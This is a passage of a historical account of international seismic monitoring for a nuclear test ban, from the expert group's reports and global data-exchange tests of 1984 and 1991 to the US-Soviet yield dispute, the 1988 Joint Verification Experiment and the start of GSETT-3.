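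They also disagreed about whether to try out the system before a treaty existed. Norway wanted to begin planning a trial immediately and have results by the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed a trial with 45 to 50 stations and three centres, but only after a treaty had entered into force. American and Japanese experts privately asked their Soviet colleagues whether they would take part sooner, but got no clear answer. The Group recommended a trial in its report but left the detailed planning until the forum had decided what to do next.

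### The report of March 1978

The Group delivered its first report, a consensus document, on 9 March 1978. It proposed a network of more than 50 stations, the exchange of their data over the weather services' telecommunication system, and international centres to process the data. The Group listed Moscow and Washington as possible sites for centres and noted that other places would also be feasible. Delegates discussed the report five days later, and the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1978) contains their statements.

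The calculations showed that the network would detect much less in the southern hemisphere, because most good stations were in the northern one. Few experts from southern countries had taken part, and the Netherlands hoped that more would join.

Estimates of what the network could detect depended on the assumptions used. Filson had calculated what three possible networks could detect. The Soviet expert asked for a fourth calculation that assumed every station performed at least as well as a modern standard type. Basham suspected that the Soviet side wanted the report to be as optimistic as possible, to support its view that national monitoring and data exchange were enough without inspections. The Canadian delegation did not object to the calculation, but wanted the report to make the calculation's limits clear.

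*Nature*'s editorial estimated that seismologists would probably detect an explosion of 1 or 2 kilotons in hard rock in most of the northern hemisphere, and might be able to identify one of 5 to 10 kilotons. It credited the Soviet Union, which had at first been hesitant to take part, with allowing the Group to use five Soviet stations in the calculations. But according to the editorial, even the informal channels through which seismologists exchanged data closed on days when the Soviet Union tested a weapon. *Nature* did not expect the Soviet Union to supply data routinely before a treaty.

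The design was also largely theoretical. Countries had never exchanged such detailed measurements daily, and the codes for sending them did not yet exist. Sweden offered to set up and pay for a temporary data centre for a trial. It also offered to finance a permanent one, arguing that the major nuclear powers and their allies should not run all the centres. The United States supported a trial and a new mandate.

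### The three-power talks

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began their talks on a comprehensive ban in Geneva in 1977. Other members of the forum did not take part, but the talks made the Group's work seem more urgent. Basham told his government after the February session that the recommendations might matter more than anyone had first expected. A year later the Dutch delegate hoped for a treaty that summer that would enter into force early in 1979. He warned that the monitoring system would not be ready in time, because a trial and its evaluation would take about a year.

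Ringdal (1987) records that the three governments agreed on several verification measures, including an international exchange of seismic data, further data from high-quality stations inside their own territories, and arrangements for inspecting the site of a suspicious event. The Group was working only on the international exchange. Its network was for all the parties to a future treaty, including those without monitoring systems, while the United States intended to rely mainly on its own stations. Agreement on the Group's design could not by itself have produced agreement among the three governments.

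The Group received a new mandate on 9 May 1978 to study how to conduct a trial. The Committee on Disarmament's *Second Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1979) turned the design into working instructions. (The forum was called the Committee on Disarmament from 1979 until early 1984.) Its appendices explained how to take the Level I measurements, measure amplitudes for calculating magnitude, and code the results for transmission. The forum renewed the mandate again on 7 August 1979, with no end date, this time to prepare detailed instructions for a global test and to review national research.

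The three-power talks stopped in 1980 without a treaty. The Group needed no new decision to continue, because its mandate was open-ended. It held its tenth session that July, as it reported to the Committee on Disarmament (1980), and then met twice a year. Member governments also continued to contribute research. In August 1982, for instance, Norway's delegation submitted the *Working Paper on a Prototype System for International Exchange of Seismological Data* (1982).

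Much of the new work was practical. In the first half of October 1980, 101 stations reported Level I data for a common database. The organisers had cut the list of measurements from about 50 to about ten to keep the task manageable. In its third report, to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), the Group concluded from experience so far that taking the measurements by hand was a heavy burden, as Japan's expert had warned in 1977. Automatic methods looked promising, but nobody had yet shown that a computer could extract the full list of measurements.

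The Group also ran three trials of the weather network. Fourteen countries took part in the first, in late 1980, when many messages never arrived and others arrived more than once. Twenty-one countries took part in the second, a year later. The organisers had left two of them off the list they gave the meteorological organisation, and most messages from those two never circulated. A few long-distance circuits delivered 95 per cent of their messages, but the overall rate was lower. About one character in 2,000 arrived wrong.

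The last of these trials, in autumn 1982, involved only five countries but much more data. Three of them sent two weeks of artificial data, representing 68 stations, to experimental centres in the other two. The centres received 97 per cent of the messages, and most of the losses probably occurred at the sending end. The network could evidently handle the volume, but the Group still had no significant experience of sending data from Africa, South America or Antarctica.

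The World Meteorological Organization authorised regular use of its network for Level I data from 1 December 1983. In March 1984 the Group unanimously adopted its third report, which drew on more than 200 national papers. The report included a preliminary operations manual for the data centres and instructions for a test of the whole system.

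## The first two global tests, 1984 and 1991

By March 1984 the Group knew that the weather services' network could carry seismic readings between some countries, but nobody had yet tested the whole process, from a station's recording to a finished list of events. The trials of 1980 to 1982 had tested only the transmission of messages. In its third report to the Conference on Disarmament, the Group described automatic processing at the data centres as one of the system's most complex problems. It also agreed that nobody could accurately estimate what a global network would detect without testing one.

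The Group held its first global test, GSETT-1, from 15 October to 14 December 1984. The aim was to find out whether countries around the world could measure their seismic signals every day, send the readings (Level I data) to international centres and get back a list of located events. The main phase of the second test, GSETT-2, ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. It added recorded waveforms (Level II data), much faster communication links and a tighter schedule.

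Neither test required a nuclear explosion because, as Console notes, the data came mainly from natural earthquakes. These happen every day, in many sizes and places, and data centre staff don't know about them in advance. Seismologists detect and locate earthquakes in the same way as explosions, so governments could rehearse monitoring a test ban before they had agreed on one, and without disclosing anything about their own weapons. Earthquakes were less useful for practising identification, since seismologists also need recordings of explosions for comparison.

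### Setting up the 1984 test

Peter McGregor of Australia, the test's co-ordinator, sent invitations in November 1983. Twenty-seven countries had agreed to take part by August 1984, and ten more joined after a further appeal. The Group's fourth report, *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (Conference on Disarmament, 1986), lists 75 stations in 37 countries.

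Each government chose which stations to offer, and most stations were in Europe and North America. The Soviet Union, with about a sixth of the world's land, supplied readings from one station, at Obninsk near Moscow. Because the network was so uneven, the Group treated the test as a trial of procedures. It drew no conclusions about the smallest event a finished system could detect.

Equipment varied just as widely. *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts* (North and Basham, 1985) describes a station at Glen Almond in Quebec that belonged to a telemetered network of 19 stations and recorded ground motion in three directions, at short and long periods. At most stations, though, analysts still took measurements from analogue records. Only 15 stations, in six countries, used computers to pick out signals and help measure them.

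Three experimental international data centres received the readings. One was in Stockholm and another in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington. The third, known as the Moscow centre, was in Obninsk, about 100 kilometres from the capital. Equipment at Obninsk punched the incoming messages onto paper tape for a computer to read. The Group had hoped for a fourth centre in Lima, but there was too little time to prepare and the weather network's circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

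Carl Romney, who had given Congress the pessimistic American estimates a quarter of a century earlier, helped prepare the Arlington centre. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) describes nine months of work there. Staff wrote new software to decode messages, enlarged the database to hold all the Level I measurements and trained analysts from other American institutions.

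### From a station's reading to an entry in the list

If an earthquake strikes off the coast of Japan during the test, its P wave reaches a station in South Dakota about twelve minutes later. The station is one of three whose recordings the Arlington staff analysed. A computer there looks for signals in the same way as NORSAR's, by comparing an average over two seconds with an average over a minute, at frequencies between 0.7 and 4 hertz. It marks a possible signal when the shorter average is four times the longer one. Romney and colleagues report that the original settings were a ratio of three and a lower limit of 0.5 hertz. The stricter settings produced far fewer false alarms and missed no real signals among the events the staff tried them on.

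An analyst then looks at the recording, discards it if it is a false alarm, and otherwise measures the arrival time, amplitude and period of the wave. The minimum list has 13 measurements, and a large earthquake can yield more than 50 on the full list. The analyst can add a short code for the type of event, such as a distant earthquake or a quarry blast. The national facility puts the day's readings into a coded message, typically about 1,100 characters long, and passes it to the national weather centre. If all goes well, the message reaches the three international centres within half an hour.

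A single arrival time is not enough to locate an earthquake, so each centre had to find other readings from the same event. Stockholm and Washington used a program written by Swedish seismologists. Such programs take a possible location and origin time, calculate when the P wave should have reached each station, and look for readings that fit. The Swedish program also checked whether the amplitudes were consistent, using estimates of the background noise at each station. In Moscow, a computer listed all the P-wave arrivals in time order and an analyst sorted them into groups by eye. A second program then calculated a location for each group and dropped stations whose times fitted badly.

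A seismologist at each centre reviewed the results. In the main phase of the test, from 27 October, reviewers rejected 17 per cent of the automatic solutions in Stockholm, 19 per cent in Washington and 1 per cent in Moscow. Sometimes the program had split one earthquake into two, or had built an event out of signals that belonged to another. The analysts' codes helped reveal these errors. A signal that a station had marked as local, for example, could not have come from an earthquake on the other side of the world.

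If the Japanese earthquake passes this review, the centre adds it to the list with its origin time, latitude, longitude, depth and magnitude. The centre sends out a preliminary list about a week after the event and a final bulletin after about two weeks. In the last fortnight of the test, three-quarters of the events in the final bulletins had already appeared in the preliminary lists, less than 100 kilometres from their final positions, and about 15 per cent were new.

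### Where the messages went missing

The participants exchanged nearly 4,000 messages over the weather network, including about 2,400 original messages with station readings. On average, 74 per cent of the messages with readings reached the centres at the first attempt. The figure rose to 83 per cent after the centres asked for missing messages to be resent.

Delivery rates differed greatly between regions, with 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru. When the Group pooled everything that had reached at least one centre, it had 89 per cent of the data from the northern hemisphere's stations and 44 per cent from the southern hemisphere's. The total was about three-quarters, mainly because so many of the stations were in the north. It would have been about two-thirds at the same rates if each hemisphere had had the same number of stations. The missing southern data mattered more than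 their volume suggests, because the south had few other stations to make up for them.

Some of this was due to equipment. The circuits to Africa and South America ran at 50 or 75 bits a second, and the Group thought they were unlikely to carry large amounts of data until the weather services improved them. Australia and New Zealand had agreed in advance not to relay the readings between Melbourne and Wellington because doing so might interfere with weather reports.

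The Group concluded that organisational problems were probably the largest cause of lost messages. Countries announced their participation late, used the wrong message headings or changed them during the test. The weather centres needed four to six weeks to implement new routing instructions, but the test had allowed less than two weeks for preparation. McGregor used weekly reports from the participants, which had not been part of the plan, to find and remove some of the bottlenecks. Six countries that had not connected to the weather network in time sent their readings by telex.

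The procedure for recovering lost messages was too slow. Each centre made its own requests, roughly every five days, so national staff often had to send the same message several times. Of the requested messages that reached Stockholm, 64 (58 per cent) arrived too late to use. About 30 per cent of the messages reaching the centres were duplicates, including one that arrived 24 times.

Staff at the centres also had to spend hours preparing messages for the computers, because nearly half departed in some way from the agreed coding format. Many national facilities still typed their messages by hand.

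The test also gave the Group a better measure of how much work the stations had to do, which had worried the Japanese expert in 1977. One analyst per station could generally do the job in an eight-hour day, and some countries needed only two hours. But most stations managed this by sending only the short list of measurements. Only 15 of the 75 tried the full list that Sweden had wanted, and they sent the additional measurements far less often than the basic ones. Local activity could overwhelm a station's staff. Some stations reported several hundred quarry blasts, and Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus. At other stations, analysts left out small local events because they thought the readings would be useless.

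### Three centres, three lists

The centres located 953 different events in the 49 days of the main phase, or about 19 a day, but their lists differed considerably. Each column of the table shows how many events one centre located and what share of them the other two also located.

| | Moscow | Stockholm | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Events located, 27 October to 14 December** | 415 | 761 | 757 |
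| Also located by Moscow | – | 47% | 48% |
| Also located by Stockholm | 87% | – | 80% |
| Also located by Washington | 87% | 80% | – |
| **Events located, 1 to 14 December only** | 154 | 208 | 215 |
| Also located by Moscow | – | 69% | 66% |
| Also located by Stockholm | 93% | – | 84% |
| Also located by Washington | 92% | 87% | – |

Part of the difference arose because some messages reached one centre and not another, and because not all the centres accepted readings from countries that had joined late. The rest came from the centres' methods. The Moscow program gave reliable locations only when it had readings from more than eight to ten stations. The other two centres followed the Group's guidance to maximise the chance of finding new events, and about two-fifths of Stockholm's events were based on readings from only four or five stations.

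It is hard to say which list was better. Most of Moscow's events appeared in the other lists too, so they were probably real, but Moscow missed more than half of what the others found. A centre looking for small nuclear tests can't ignore weak events. But a computer can occasionally fit a location to four or five unrelated signals, and the Group acknowledged it did not yet know how many of these small events had happened.

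The centres were supposed to compare their results before issuing each final bulletin. They had so much work that they managed this only in the last two weeks, when they exchanged draft bulletins, explained differences and sometimes revised their own entries. The lower half of the table shows that agreement improved. Much of the improvement came from Moscow, which rose to 11 events a day from about 7.5 before December, while the other two centres hardly changed. Comparing drafts probably helped, but all three centres were also getting more practised, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

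The bulletins contained little that would help a government identify an explosion. For up to 75 per cent of events, the uncertainty in the depth was larger than the depth, so an analyst could not have used the figure to rule out a nuclear test. Depths were much more precise where stations had reported the reflection from the surface above the source. Surface-wave magnitude, the other main aid to identification, was available from Stockholm for at most a fifth of the events above magnitude 4.5. The centres could not match about half of the reported signals with a signal from any other station.

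### The Soviet change of 1986

In March 1986 the Group told the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that the test had been very successful overall, and postponed the question of what to do next until the summer. Its members disagreed about how much the work should depend on progress towards a treaty. Some delegations considered the two "organically linked", while others said that the state of the negotiations was outside the Group's technical responsibilities.

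At the July session, the Soviet Union backed the exchange of waveforms. Until then, the Group's design had called for waveforms only on request. A reading contains only what an analyst at the station decided to measure. With the waveform, seismologists elsewhere can measure the arrival time again, look for a faint reflection that would give the depth, or find a signal the station's analyst missed. A government that sends waveforms therefore gives up some control over how others interpret its data. Also in July, American scientists began setting up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. On 15 August the Conference issued the USSR's two-page working paper, *Seismic verification of the non-conducting of nuclear tests* (1986).

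Technical progress had also made the exchange of waveforms more practical. In 1985 NORSAR had held a workshop for the whole Conference after opening its new small array. According to Ringdal and colleagues, 84 people from 41 countries attended, and the demonstrations gave the Group's work fresh momentum. The 1984 test had also shown that digital equipment made measurements at the stations less laborious and more precise.

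According to its 1988 progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, the Group decided at its July 1986 session to hold another large experiment. It settled the main purpose in 1987 and set out the revised design in its fifth report (Conference on Disarmament, 1989), submitted in March 1989. Under the new system, participants would rapidly exchange both readings and waveforms. Stations, including arrays, would have to meet common technical standards. Each government would authorise a national data centre to collect data from the country's stations and send them to several international centres, which would analyse the data and make them available to every participant.

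### The test of 1991

The Group prepared more thoroughly this time. It set up the equipment, ran short trials of parts of the system, and held a rehearsal before the full test. Peter Basham, the Canadian seismologist who had reported on the Group's early arguments in the 1970s, was the co-ordinator. Ann Kerr of the United States compiled a reference manual on exchanging seismic data.

Thirty-four countries supplied data for 42 consecutive days from 60 stations, 12 of which were arrays. More than 100 people worked at the national data centres, and some countries ran a centre for another country or did part of its analysis. The staff detected and measured each signal, usually with a computer, then sent the measurements to the international centres, in most cases with a segment of the waveform.

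There were now four international centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, with high-speed links between them. Each produced its own list of events. The centres exchanged these lists daily and took turns merging them into a final bulletin, due within seven days instead of the two weeks allowed in 1984. If an event remained unclear, a centre could ask a country for more waveforms.

The national centres sent about 500 million bytes of data in 1991, according to preliminary results that the Group gave to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). This was nearly 200 times the volume of the original messages reporting readings in 1984, which contained roughly 2.6 million characters. In 1991 the international centres received about 65,000 signal detections from 57 stations, and more than 80,000 waveform segments from 47 of those stations.

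Communications worked far better than in 1984. Many countries used public data networks or direct connections between computers, and a satellite link between Moscow and Washington came into service a week after the test began. Several countries still had only the weather network, which was useful for readings but only moderately successful with waveforms and long bulletins. Less than 2 per cent of messages had format errors, whereas nearly half had some kind of irregularity in 1984. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to be explained by the definitions alone.

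Waveforms also improved the event lists, especially the depth estimates. Analysts at the international centres requested waveform segments from national centres and found several hundred unreported signals in them.

Other problems persisted. About 20 per cent of the detections arrived after the deadline. Final bulletins were generally a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late. Some centres were slow to answer requests for data because their software failed or they had too few staff. National staff had calculated about 5,000 locations from their own stations' data, but the international centres used these less than the Group had expected.

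The stations were still very unevenly distributed. More countries from Africa and South America took part than in the preparatory trials, but about half the stations were in or near Europe. In that region, the network detected large numbers of quarry blasts and rock bursts (sudden failures of rock, often in mines) with magnitudes from 1 to 4. Elsewhere, much larger events could go undetected. More than half of the reported signals again matched no event on the lists. Many probably came from small local events that only one station had recorded.

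Even some of the larger events seemed to be in the wrong place. Most large earthquakes occur along the boundaries between tectonic plates, whose positions seismologists know well, but the locations in the bulletins were scattered around these boundaries. The Group decided that analysts should review the bulletins again, without the time pressure of the test, and compare them with the lists of established earthquake agencies. This independent check was another advantage of working with earthquakes, which other institutions also recorded.

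By 1991, fifteen years after it was founded, the Group had tested how to collect data on seismic events and locate them on a global scale. It had not yet studied how to identify an event's source, which a government would need to do before it could accuse another of cheating. The Group's members regarded this step as crucial for governments, and the 1991 data gave them a common basis to start studying it.

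### From four centres to one

Although the four centres had shared data and compared their lists every day, only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. About 60 per cent had been reported by at least three, and the rest by only one or two. Faster links and a common supply of waveforms had not been enough to make the results essentially the same. Agreement had not necessarily become worse since 1984, because it is harder for four centres to agree than for two.

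For its third test, the Group changed the design to a single international centre. The 1984 and 1991 tests provide several reasons for this. Running four centres meant receiving, storing and analysing the same data four times, then merging the results. In 1991 the centres also received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. And if the centres had produced different lists during a real dispute, each side could have cited the one that suited it.

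The Soviet Union had insisted on several centres in 1977, but the case for them had always been more political than technical. By 1991 governments also had less need of a second centre to check the first, because if they could all obtain the waveforms, their own seismologists could repeat the analysis and object to any result they thought wrong. The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 may also have made the change to a single centre easier by removing the government that had pressed hardest for several.

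The Group aimed to complete its technical evaluation, which became its sixth report, at its March 1992 session. A single centre would avoid the disagreements between bulletins, but every participant would depend on that centre's software and staff. The third test would have to show that one centre could handle the whole network's data quickly enough for governments to use the results.

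## American and Soviet joint measurements, 1986 to 1988

The Group largely avoided the question of how to estimate an explosion's yield. A comprehensive ban would not require such estimates, since any explosion would violate it. The 1974 treaty, however, prohibited only tests above 150 kilotons, and during the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit. American and Soviet scientists addressed this dispute by taking instruments to each other's test sites.

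### Why Soviet tests looked too large

The two countries began observing the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. The US Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. The Air Force was estimating yields with a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. The ground there absorbs more of the P waves' energy than the ground in Kazakhstan does, because the rock far below Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten.

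American seismologists had known since the mid-1960s that the Nevada formula did not work everywhere. In 1965 the United States set off Long Shot, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

A magnitude of 6.1 shows how much the choice of formula matters. Solved for the yield Y in kilotons, the Nevada and Kazakhstan formulas give:

Nevada: log10(Y) = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons

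Kazakhstan: log10(Y) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 160 kilotons

Khalturin and colleagues take the Nevada constants from work published in 1981 and the Kazakhstan constants from work published in 1992, after the dispute had ended. The US government kept its own constants secret. In the 1980s its analysts started from a Nevada-based formula and subtracted a correction for the difference in geology, so the dispute was about the size of that correction.

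*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the Air Force's scientific panel accepted the need for a correction in 1977 but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, but its choice made false accusations more likely. With the formulas above, the full correction would be about 0.4 magnitude units. Subtracting only 0.2 from 6.1 and applying the Nevada formula gives about 280 kilotons, so a test close to the limit would look like a gross violation.

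Official reports to Congress under President Reagan called Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit "likely". The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found little support for this in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons. Roughly as many American tests had estimates above the limit when measured the same way. If a country tests right at the limit, random error will make about half of those tests appear too large.

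Critics of the Soviet Union also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. The study offered another possible explanation, that Moscow had moved its high-yield tests there from Novaya Zemlya. It included yield estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and others for the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986. With a correction of 0.35 units, P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons. Averaging the two methods where surface-wave data were also available lowered the highest estimate to 161 kilotons, and the six then averaged almost exactly 150.

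### How accurate was seismology?

American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a government planning to cheat could not control whether an estimate would be too high or too low. A 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and an equal chance of being measured above 600.

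Seismologists could reduce the random part of the error by combining several kinds of wave. If Z methods have independent errors and the same uncertainty factor K, their combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5.

Averaging does not remove a systematic error, such as a wrong correction for geology. To remove that kind of error, seismologists needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. Under the 1974 treaty, the two sides would exchange such data, but only after ratification. The US Senate hesitated to approve the treaty partly because it doubted the yield estimates, so the dispute over the estimates delayed the data that could have settled it. Many experts also doubted the value of Soviet figures that nobody could check independently.

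### The stations of 1986

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private US campaign group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site. These were the first American instruments near the site. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. Under a new agreement in June 1987, the partners moved the three stations and planned two more.

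The programme also included chemical explosions of known size. A recording made 255 kilometres from a 10-ton explosion shows its signal clearly, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint American-Soviet explosions on 2 and 3 September 1987. Two 9-ton explosions in central Kazakhstan had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, a little above the 2.9 predicted by the Kazakhstan formula. The third, a 20-ton explosion at the nuclear test site, broke through to the surface and had a magnitude of only 2.7, compared with a predicted 3.2.

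These results mattered more for a comprehensive ban than for the 150-kiloton limit. A fully decoupled 5-kiloton test would also have a magnitude of about 3.1. The recordings showed that nearby stations could detect signals of that size, but not whether analysts could tell such a test from a mine blast. Seismologists also disagreed about how far they could generalise from a few sites in Kazakhstan to the rest of the Soviet Union.

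The agreement also showed that Moscow would accept American seismometers on its territory. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from the country. A year later, the administration told Congress that such stations would "serve no practical purpose" for checking its preferred method.

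### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion's shock wave at close range. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one holding the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and progressively shortens it, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can estimate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons and said it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

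Van der Vink and Paine argue that CORRTEX and seismology both infer the yield from how the ground moves, and so both depend on the rock, although officials called CORRTEX a direct measurement and seismology an indirect one. CORRTEX also depends on careful placement. For an explosion of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the crushed end of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the CORRTEX estimates from one time interval ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. A narrower interval gave an average of 60, but analysts needed experience of similar explosions to know which to use.

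The congressional study concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could match the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX. It described CORRTEX as a good way to establish the yields of a few calibration explosions, after which foreign teams would no longer need to go to the site. Van der Vink had directed this study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so neither was neutral. But their motives do not affect their central technical point, which was that seismologists needed an independent measurement at the Soviet site and CORRTEX could provide one.

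### The joint experiment of 1988

In December 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American scientists use CORRTEX on one or two explosions at its test site. In the resulting Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off one nuclear explosion on its own territory, and scientists from the other side measured the shock wave on site.

The first joint test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and several dozen Soviet scientists attended. According to press reports, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit, using the method the Americans considered unreliable. American officials said the yield was clearly below 150 kilotons. The CORRTEX readings were consistent with this, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3,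 a reading of 163 is compatible with a true yield of 125. The United States had been treating similar results from Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

The Soviet explosion followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Seismologists outside the official experiment made their own estimates of its yield. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined magnitudes from body waves and surface waves and obtained 113 kilotons. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used Lg waves recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres and obtained 118 kilotons.

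The NORESS array in Norway recorded P waves from both explosions and measured magnitudes of 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Ringdal and colleagues use this contrast to illustrate why Washington was suspicious. The contrast exaggerates the difference between the two sites, since the formulas predict a gap of less than half a unit for equal yields near 150 kilotons. Most of the measured 1.8-unit gap must come from other effects, such as the paths the waves took to this one array, which is why seismologists average P-wave magnitudes from many stations.

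### Measuring yield with Lg waves

Lg waves stay in the crust and bypass the hot rock deep beneath Nevada, so they largely avoid the distortion that affects P waves. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli estimated the yields of Soviet tests from Lg waves on old paper records. NORSAR had digital recordings from many instruments, so its scientists could average the strength of the Lg signal over time, a range of frequencies and the whole array.

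Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, studied 96 explosions at the main Soviet testing area for large explosions. For the 35 with the best data, Lg magnitudes from arrays in Norway and West Germany typically agreed to within about 0.03 units, or about 10 per cent in yield. For the same Lg magnitude, explosions in the south-west of the testing area had P-wave magnitudes about 0.15 units higher than those in the north-east. On the Kazakhstan formula, this would make a south-western explosion look nearly 60 per cent larger than a north-eastern one. Many of the tests that had aroused American suspicion were in the southern part of the area.

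But consistent magnitudes alone do not give a yield in kilotons. When Ringdal and Marshall wrote, the published literature discussed the yield of only one explosion in this area, a shallow blast in 1965 that dug a crater for a reservoir. Soviet scientists had reported a rule that the crater's radius in metres equals 51 times the 3.4th root of the yield in kilotons. The radius was 204 metres, four times 51, which gives a yield of 4 to the power 3.4, or about 111 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall used this figure to anchor their scale and warned that the absolute yields remained significantly uncertain.

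For the joint experiment of September 1988, the large Norwegian array gave an Lg magnitude of 5.969, almost the same as the 5.97 that Priestley and colleagues measured much closer to the explosion. Their conversion gives a yield of 118 kilotons, while a formula for Nevada printed in the congressional study would give about 138. Both yields are below the limit, but the difference shows that converting the magnitude to a yield introduced more uncertainty than measuring the magnitude.

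In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests, which gave further support to Lg estimates. NORSAR had Lg magnitudes for four of the more recent tests, and all four fell within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. This was a small sample, and for American tests in Nevada, Lg estimates were less accurate than P-wave estimates, with an uncertainty factor of 1.74 compared with 1.45. Combining P waves, Lg waves and surface waves reduced the factor to 1.33.

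### Ratification

The experiment gave both governments practical experience of on-site measurement while they were renegotiating the treaty's verification rules. In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate voted unanimously to consent to ratification of the treaty, which by then had detailed new verification protocols.

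The effect of the experiment is hard to separate from that of improving relations between the two countries. Seismic evidence had already pointed to Soviet compliance before 1988. The Reagan administration's insistence on CORRTEX had also delayed ratification, and some officials intended it to slow progress towards a comprehensive ban. Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in September 1988 that opponents of a ban within the government saw the method's limitations as an advantage, because the more time negotiators spent on a technique that could not detect secret tests, the easier it would be to resist pressure for a complete ban. When President Bush sent the treaty to the Senate, his administration said it would need an unspecified period of experience before considering any further limits on testing.

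### Access for two countries

Direct access allowed American and Soviet scientists to measure an explosion on site and compare the result with its seismic signal. The Group's data exchanges could not provide this comparison, because earthquake recordings could not show how strongly a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan shakes the ground. The two governments also moved much faster, carrying out their experiment nine months after the agreement of December 1987. The Group took almost five years from deciding to hold a second global test to starting its main phase in 1991, but it had the much larger task of agreeing procedures with dozens of countries and building a system they could all use.

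The joint experiment was also much less open. The US government refused to publish its measurements of the Soviet explosion or the yields the Soviet Union had supplied for five earlier tests. Campaigners sued for the data and said Soviet officials had agreed to release it, but the case was dismissed after the Soviet Union broke up. Other countries therefore had to rely on the two governments or on their own seismologists. Norway could check the Soviet explosion independently because it had an excellent seismic array and years of recordings from the same test site.

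The experiment also did not show how to find a secret test. Both explosions took place at known sites and at announced times, and CORRTEX works only if the host country allows foreign engineers to install a cable beforehand. Lg waves were of limited help with explosions below about 50 kilotons, because only stations within 2,000 kilometres could reliably record them well enough to be useful. Ringdal (1989) noted that seismologists still had no reliable way to distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar yield.

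The cooperation that began in 1986 produced a lasting source of data. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey set up a Joint Seismic Program with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1984 the Soviet Union had given the Group readings from only one station, but by 1993 the joint programme had eleven stations running in the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more. A comparable number of stations in the United States sent data to Russia.

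## The third global test and the prototype data centre, 1995 to 2000

By the time treaty negotiations opened in Geneva in 1994, the Group was planning its third global test, GSETT-3. The main phases of the first two tests had lasted only a few weeks, but this time the Group wanted to run a complete monitoring system every day, much as a treaty organisation would have to. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (1994) explained the plan to the negotiating committee in a report that March. *GSETT 3* (1994), a planning paper published in June, called it an "operationally realistic test".

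The negotiators had not yet decided what the system would have to do, so one aim of the test was to build a system that its designers could adapt as the requirements became clear. Ola Dahlman, the Group's chairman, later told member states that engineers normally receive clear requirements at the outset, and that the Group would have benefited from more guidance (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). Full operation began on 1 January 1995 and continued for more than three years after the Group's last session.

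### Two kinds of station and one centre

Primary stations sent their waveforms continuously to a single experimental data centre in Arlington, Virginia. The Group had chosen a single centre because the four centres of 1991 had duplicated one another's work and produced different lists. The centre's computers searched the waveforms for signals, so the system no longer depended on measurements made by hand at each station. This largely ended the argument, begun in 1977, about how many measurements a station should report.

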